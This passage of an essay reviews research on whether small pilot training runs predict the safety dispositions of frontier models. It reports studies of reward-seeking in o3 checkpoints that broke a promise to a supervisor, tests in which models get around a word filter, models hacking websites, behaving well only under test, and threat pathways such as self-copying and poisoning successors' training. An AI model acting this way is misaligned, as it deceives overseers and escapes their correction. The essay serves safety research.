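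The weights themselves may be predictable too. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied the total change that reinforcement learning makes to a weight matrix. Its largest component is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers:

ΔW ≈ s · u vᵀ

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this replaces about 17 million numbers with about 8,000. The component accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning, and it grew almost linearly, so the researchers could predict the final update from an early stretch of training. But they judged the approximation by how well the model reasoned. A change in honesty, for example, could depend on the part of the update that the approximation leaves out.

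### How a trait spreads

A trait can become more common without doing anything to earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. The average of w is 1, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. Then

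change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w · Δs]

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when training reinforces answers that show the trait, whether or not the trait itself is the reason. For example, if answers that mention the grader also tend to be more careful, mentions of the grader will become more common even if the reward depends only on care. The second term, transmission, covers changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for a property of the text, such as the number of apologies, but it can be nonzero for the model's internal values, which can change for the same text as the weights change.

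The researchers trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tracked features of its internal values. They held these values fixed for each answer, so a feature's average could change only through selection, as the model gave some answers more often and others less. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, but the size and path of the change differed between features. The Price equation also accounted accurately for the changes, but it is true by definition, so its accuracy is mostly a check on the measurements. A developer forecasting a target run has only the early correlation to work from.

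Even a correct forecast of a change's direction can leave its size uncertain. Suppose answers with some trait succeed 60 percent of the time and other answers 50 percent, and each update makes a correct answer 10 percent more likely relative to a wrong one. Each update then multiplies the odds that an answer has the trait by 1.06/1.05, an increase of a little under 1 percent.

| Share of answers with the trait at the start | After 250 updates | After 750 updates |
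|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 55% |

A pilot that stops at 250 updates would show the trait as a minor habit or barely at all, depending on the model, but by update 750 the trait would dominate either model. In practice, the trait's correlation with reward changes as the model improves, so its growth would be less regular.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader rewards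 and does that.

If a developer spreads the same training over 1,000 environments instead of 10, the model gets a hundredth as much practice at a trick that works in only one of them, while reward-seeking can earn reward in all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can take over even from a very rare start when the environments are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. If this holds for real models, a pilot that trains only on math problems will understate reward-seeking in a target run with thousands of kinds of task, even if the pilot is just as large.

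Task difficulty may also matter. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied why models' written reasoning sometimes turns into apparently nonsensical language. Koller proves that RLVR puts no limit on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, does. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that the pretrained model could not be prompted to do. A pilot on easy tasks could therefore end with readable reasoning even though a target run on harder tasks might drift.

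### Reward-seeking during one o3 run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a disposition changes in a frontier model. It examines several checkpoints from one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

Reward-seeking is hard to see because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one way of writing a Python list and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

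grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

In both copies, the users want the opposite of what the grader wants, so a positive gap can't come from trying to please the users. Other versions set what the grader wants against what OpenAI's leadership wants or what a fictional EU law requires. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gaps in the grader's favor tended to grow during the run, though more on some tests than others. Gaps between the other parties changed little.

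In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the odds ratio from about 2 to about 68.

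With roughly 300 trials per condition, such a difference can't be due to chance in the trials. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports the same pattern in a second test, about falsifying reports. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure pointed to the right party each time. The average gap was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests and 33 for the unmodified model.

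A developer who had treated the early o3 checkpoint as a pilot would have predicted the direction of the change correctly, but the gap at that point was only a fifth of its later size. An ordinary honesty test might have missed the change, which was in how far the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. Before the fine-tuning, the early checkpoint already broke its promise much more than 40 percent of the time, and the late one broke it about 87 percent of the time.

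All this comes from one run, so we can't tell whether another seed would have produced the same trend. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 would therefore have been a misleading pilot for o3. But the two models differ in data, size and training methods, and any of these could explain the different results. The attempt was also a course project, and its null result is weaker evidence if the planted beliefs took hold less well in Olmo 3.

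### Repeating reinforcement learning with new seeds

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, 60 times. Every run started from the same weights and used the same 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about the model itself, in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9. In half the runs, the model was simply asked for a rating, and in the other half it was told that it could use the reward to shape itself.

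No two runs ended up quite the same. Some models claimed to have human feelings, one kind spoke like a party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense or said their own answers deserved full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions called themselves anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. These runs clearly show that the seed alone can change a model's character, but the setup made this unusually easy because the model graded itself and nothing external kept the runs similar. Zhong calls the work a toy project.

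With an outside grader, the results can be much more uniform. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes runs that rewarded two models for not calling themselves language models, without specifying what they should be instead. Mistral 7B took on the persona of a Catholic American woman in most runs. Llama 3.1 8B took on a wider range of personas, mostly rural and working-class Americans. Predicting Llama's spread from the Mistral runs would have underestimated it, so researchers have to measure the spread between seeds separately for each starting model.

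Earlier training can matter even when the current task is the same. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments to see how an agent's training history affects the goals it pursues there. Frontier models also go through several training stages, so a pilot that skips or reorders stages tests a different training process.

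These are all small systems. There appears to be no public study that repeats reinforcement learning at close to o3's scale and compares the resulting dispositions. Academic groups are unlikely to run one, since Lambert warns that complete frontier post-training is quickly becoming too expensive for them. A developer could do it more cheaply by starting several runs from one pretrained model, which would at least show how much of the variation arises after pretraining.

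Developers may be able to study some traits without long reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, attribute many of the safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini to supervised fine-tuning. They traced two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written the example answers. Having another model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. A pilot that uses different example answers could therefore miss a trait that the full-size model will have. But supervised fine-tuning is usually short, so a developer can often repeat it on the full-size model with several seeds and sources of examples before the long reinforcement learning begins.

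## What evidence would justify relying on pilots for safety?

Suppose a developer closely inspects a trained pilot and finds no sign of deception. This is more reassuring about the target run if chance events early in training have little effect on the finished model. The forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) calls such effects path dependence. Training is highly path-dependent if small changes to the process can change how the final model behaves, especially in unfamiliar situations.

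### Consistency over time and between runs

At the high extreme of path dependence, the circuits a model learns first determine how it turns out. These circuits vary from run to run but persist throughout training, so the model's general character changes little in the later part, even if it becomes much more capable. At the low extreme, the order in which a model learns things makes no difference to the result. All runs produce the same outcome, but they may do so through a late reorganization in which new circuits replace old ones.

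Pilots and midway inspections therefore work best under opposite conditions. In one of the post's examples, an earlier feature determines whether a model becomes willing to accept correction or tends to deceive. A good result in a pilot is then a poor guide to the target run, but a researcher who finds willingness to accept correction late in the target run can expect it to last. In another example, a powerful component forms near the end of every run and destroys whichever trait was there before. A safe trait found midway would then disappear, but a completed pilot would have revealed the late component.

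These examples assume that a process is consistent either over time or between runs, but not both. The post leaves open whether this is true in general. If the two kinds of consistency can vary separately, there are four possibilities: a process can be consistent in both ways, only over time, only between runs, or in neither way.

| | Runs end up alike | Runs end up different |
|---|---|---|
| Early properties last | Pilots and midway inspection both work | Only midway inspection works |
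| Early properties get replaced | Only completed pilots work | Neither works |

Both kinds of consistency can occur together, as they do with induction heads. A commenter on the post raised these as evidence against path dependence because models of many sizes form them at around the same point in training, though the commenter also found that the timing is very sensitive to how a model represents the positions of words. The ability also lasts, even though different heads come to provide it. In the grammar experiment, by contrast, some models learned the right rule and others the wrong one, depending on the seed.

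Another commenter argued that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, so developers could choose a process partly for how consistent it is. Reinforcement learning is likely to be less consistent than pretraining, because the model generates its own training data. The varied personas of the self-graded models and the growing grader gap in o3 fit this expectation, but the two results come from very different systems.

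Pilots can help determine which cell of the table applies. A researcher could train 20 small agents, test their goals halfway through and again at the end, and compare the results. If half the agents end up with the wrong goal and the midway test identifies most of those, that is some reason to use the same test on the target run. The pilots would then be useful even though their outcomes can't predict the target's.

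All four cells describe runs of the same size, so even if every seed gives the same result, a larger model may give a different one.

### What a clean set of pilots proves

Suppose a bad outcome has probability p in each run. The chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who sees no bad outcome can reject, at the usual 95 percent level, every value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that survives is

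p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, so showing that an outcome is rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

The bound holds only for runs with the same recipe and scale as the pilots. Extending it to the target run requires an assumption about how the probability of the outcome changes with compute. The table applies the three slopes from the earlier example of 60 pilots to a target run with 1,000 times the pilots' compute. The odds of the outcome rise 2.5-fold with the shallow curve, 20-fold with the middle curve, and 221-fold with the steep one.

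| Clean pilots | Upper bound at pilot scale | Target run, shallow curve | Target run, middle curve | Target run, steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 81% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| 80 | 4% | 9% | 43% | 89% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 17% | 69% |

These are the highest probabilities compatible with the clean record under each assumption, and the true ones could be much lower. But even after 300 clean pilots, the upper bound for the target run ranges from 2 to 69 percent, depending on the slope. That slope can't be estimated from the pilots if none of them shows the outcome at any size, because there is no trend to fit.

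At the prices assumed earlier, 300 runs of 10²³ FLOPs would cost about $68 million, or 30 percent of the cost of a target run of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Training the target three times would avoid extrapolating from smaller runs, but the two extra copies would cost $450 million and the bound would still be 63 percent.

The formula also holds only if the runs are independent. A developer who wants 80 reinforcement learning runs might save money by starting 20 from each of four pretrained models. If pretraining determines the outcome, the 80 runs count as only four, and the bound rises from 4 to 53 percent.

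The bound also assumes that the test catches every bad outcome. If it catches only half of them, the bound for 80 pilots doubles to 7 percent. If the test misses the same problem in every run, for example because the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, more pilots don't help.

### When the test is also a stand-in

Some dangerous abilities are too advanced for current models to show, so evaluators look for precursors, which are simpler abilities that should appear first. AI companies' frontier safety policies, which set out the protections they will apply at each level of capability, often rely on precursors for early warning.

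Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare check on whether tests of precursor abilities predict scheming. In May 2024 Apollo built the precursor tests, which measure whether a model can reason about itself and about what other people know. In one, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks, so it must notice the filter and edit its list of forbidden words. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model pursues an assigned goal, discovers that its developers or users want something else, and has the chance to deceive them. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo then ran 22 models through both sets, 100 times per test.

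A good precursor would support a rule such as "a model that scores only 0.3 on the precursors will not score above 0.1 on scheming". Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty. Some pairs had a low miss rate, but often only because a model needed a very high scheming score, such as 0.85, to count as scheming. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions were somewhat useful for prediction, but the hard versions were useless or misleading.

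The hard precursor tests often required one unusual insight. Without a hint, even very capable models scored zero because they did not check whether something was altering their output. A score of zero therefore did not show that a model was unable to scheme. This is consistent with the success of hinted tests in forecasting math scores.

Apollo Research judged this level of reliability clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. It describes the work as a research note on a small set of tests, and other precursors may do better. The match was poor partly because the scheming tests measured willingness as well as ability. General capability correlated at 0.82 with the precursor scores but only 0.41 with the scheming scores, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. But Apollo had hindsight,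 and a developer making a real forecast wouldn't know which tests were predictable.

König and colleagues describe a similar problem with ordinary benchmarks. Some researchers save money by running a model on a small part of a benchmark and estimating its full score, but these estimates fail for the most capable models. A developer who tests pilots for a precursor has to extrapolate both from the small model to the large one and from the precursor to the danger.

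### Margins in company safety frameworks

A precursor is meant to make the developer act before a model becomes dangerous. Limits on how far a model may grow between tests serve the same purpose. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms).

Such an interval is safe only if an ability can't go from negligible to dangerous within it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5 percent of the time. Four times the compute raises this to 9 percent on the middle curve from the last table, but to 96 percent on a curve ten times as steep. The developer can measure how steep the curve is for tasks that pilot models can already do, which at least gives a typical value.

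Companies also extend conclusions from one finished model to the next, so an earlier full-size model serves as the pilot. This avoids most of the jump in scale, but successive models can still differ in their data and reinforcement learning. In a risk report, Anthropic (2025) based its argument mainly on Claude Opus 4, which it had studied especially closely, and stated the conditions under which the argument would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Stating the conditions was good practice because it let readers see where the argument stopped applying.

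How close two models are depends on the measure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, with Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. A margin based on the general index would have missed most of that difference.

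A margin also needs a fixed threshold. Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons in its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz accepts the new research threshold but worries that the weapons threshold covers too few routes to harm. He also expects any frontier company to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way. Such a change would defeat the purpose of setting the threshold in advance.

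It has also become less certain what happens after a threshold is crossed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of the policy drops Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

### What Anthropic's case rests on

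Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins its argument about sabotage with prior expectations. These are based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers have found it to deliberately produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four arguments. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make such misalignment unlikely. Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and a review of how the company trained the current ones each make it somewhat unlikely. None of these is a forecast from a scaling ladder. The closest thing to a pilot is the earlier models, which Anthropic trained in similar ways and in which it saw no such misalignment.

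That last argument works only if Anthropic would have seen it. The company therefore also relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have a strong ability to evade oversight, and concedes that many of its other claims would fail without this one. Suppose each of four independent arguments would fail to reveal a badly misaligned model one time in five. All four would fail together only once in 625 times. But if all four depend on an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance of missing the model is at least 5 percent, however many arguments there are. Anthropic also says in the report's list of limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

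METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they found Anthropic's report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

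A safety argument that relies mainly on limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model. It also depends on measuring capability, which has become difficult. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February edition, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Models had already reached the top of most autonomy tests, so that claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

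METR had much more access to non-public data for the August edition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A margin gives little protection if nobody can tell whether a model has used it up.

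### A graded standard

Safety arguments could rely on pilots more than they do now, but how much evidence that would require depends on the claim. A forecast of loss requires much less evidence than a claim that some dangerous mechanism is absent.

To support any claim, pilots must follow the target's recipe, because otherwise they are draws from a different distribution. For a claim about the finished model, they must also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the stages in the same order and a similar variety of tasks. Marin has a public ladder for pretraining, but no comparable one exists for the whole process that produces a frontier model.

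Publishing a forecast in advance helps protect against hindsight. For a safety claim, the forecast should state the outcome, the test, the checkpoints to examine, the result that would count as failure, and what the developer will do if that result occurs. Marin's loss forecasts contain much of this, but a forecast of a disposition would need a test that both the developer and its critics accept beforehand.

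Researchers can test a forecasting method by fitting it to the smaller runs in a ladder and predicting the larger, held-out runs. This shows whether the method works over a known increase in compute. Even for loss, Delphi's longest such test covered a 300-fold increase, much less than the increase needed to reach a frontier run.

For abilities and structures, the rungs must also include some that have the outcome and some that don't. If a structure is absent from every rung, a method that always predicts absence will be right each time, but it will miss the structure when it first appears. The bound for clean pilots also applies to track records. Ten correct forecasts in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 26 percent, and it takes 59 correct forecasts in a row to show that a method fails less than 5 percent of the time. There are only a handful of public forecasts of loss at large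 scale, and even fewer of dangerous structures.

Repeated seeds at several sizes show whether the chance of an outcome rises or falls with scale. Pythia has ten seeds per size, but only for small models. Delphi has at most three seeds at its larger budgets. Even if a problem appears in none of three runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability is 63 percent.

Researchers also need to measure the structure itself, not only loss and test scores. They need to check their test on a positive control, a model known to have the structure. Højmark and colleagues did this when they checked their reward-seeking measure on specially trained versions of gpt-oss-120b. If a test detects a planted structure in 20 pilots out of 20, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 86 percent of such cases.

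Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones, though. The misalignment Anthropic planted in its models was not subtle. Mowshowitz adds that a model's awareness of being tested undermines an assessment most when the model is dangerously misaligned, which is when the assessment matters most.

If the pilots are too small to form a structure, the developer can give them just enough help, such as hints or fine-tuning, that only some seeds form it. By repeating the experiment with less help, the developer can estimate the model size at which unaided runs would start to form the structure. If that size is only a few times smaller or larger than the target run, the outcome is uncertain. Researchers have made such estimates for arithmetic and exam questions, but none have been made public for a dangerous disposition.

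Only checks on the target run's own checkpoints can catch a structure that never appeared in the pilots. How often to check depends on how quickly the structure can form, which pilots can help estimate. If it takes 50 billion tokens to go from first detectable to full strength, it could form completely between checkpoints 100 billion tokens apart. And if late circuits can replace early ones, the model still needs to be checked at the end of training, even after a good result halfway through.

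The table shows how these requirements add up.

| Claim about the target run | Evidence it needs | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its final loss will be near a stated value | Same recipe, advance forecast, held-out rungs | Marin's forecasts for runs of about 10²³ FLOPs |
| It will have a known ability at about a stated level | All of the above, plus repeated seeds at several sizes, some of which show the ability | The hinted forecast of Delphi's GSM8K score, made after the score was known |
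| It will form a known structure by a stated time | All of the above, plus a direct test for the structure | The formula for induction heads, which researchers fitted after the runs |
| It lacks a known dangerous structure | All of the above, plus positive controls, pilots near minimum capacity, and tests of its own checkpoints | The tests for reward-seeking in o3 checkpoints, on a single run |
| It has no dangerous structure of any kind | More than any set of pilots can provide | None |

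A developer doesn't always need the complete set. If direct tests of the finished model are good enough, they can support the fourth claim without a forecast. Pilots add warning before the run and evidence about how reliable the tests are.

### Can pilots and monitoring be enough?

Anthropic's August safety case covers only catastrophic harm from models that existed by July 15, 2026. It deals mainly with eight pathways to that harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning its successors' training data. Within those limits, the company doesn't need to show that its models contain nothing new. For harm it could still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try several times, that some attempts would happen on monitored systems, and that staff would notice at least one and respond.

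If monitoring has only a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, it still has a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of 30 independent attempts. But a model that makes a single attempt has a 90 percent chance of going undetected, and one that acts only where nobody is monitoring it has an even higher chance.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, and cites a recent failure. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

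One argument against relying on pilots is that, as König and colleagues note, researchers by definition can't use small runs to study a behavior that emerges only in larger ones. A developer who has never seen a structure also has no test designed for it and no positive control.

Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's list of eight pathways. Having an answer to each is evidence about an unlisted ninth only if Anthropic had not prepared specifically for the eight, as with a held-out test set. But Anthropic chose the pathways and then worked out a response to each, so its success with them may not carry over to others.

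The logical point is correct, but it rules out only the last claim in the table, not the narrower ones. A developer can have good grounds for saying that a model can't yet carry out a particular attack, or that a known form of reward-seeking is weak at the latest checkpoint, even if the model contains something nobody has looked for. Whether such claims are enough for safety depends on whether a new structure would give a detectable sign before it could do serious harm.

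Pilots can provide evidence on that question, though researchers have hardly used them for it. Suppose researchers listed 40 abilities and structures that form in pilots, and general-purpose monitoring, with no test designed for any of them, flagged every one before it had a large effect on behavior. The same bound would imply that at most 7 percent of structures of that kind appear without warning. A skeptic could still argue that a structure found only in frontier models may not be of that kind, particularly if it helps the model avoid detection.
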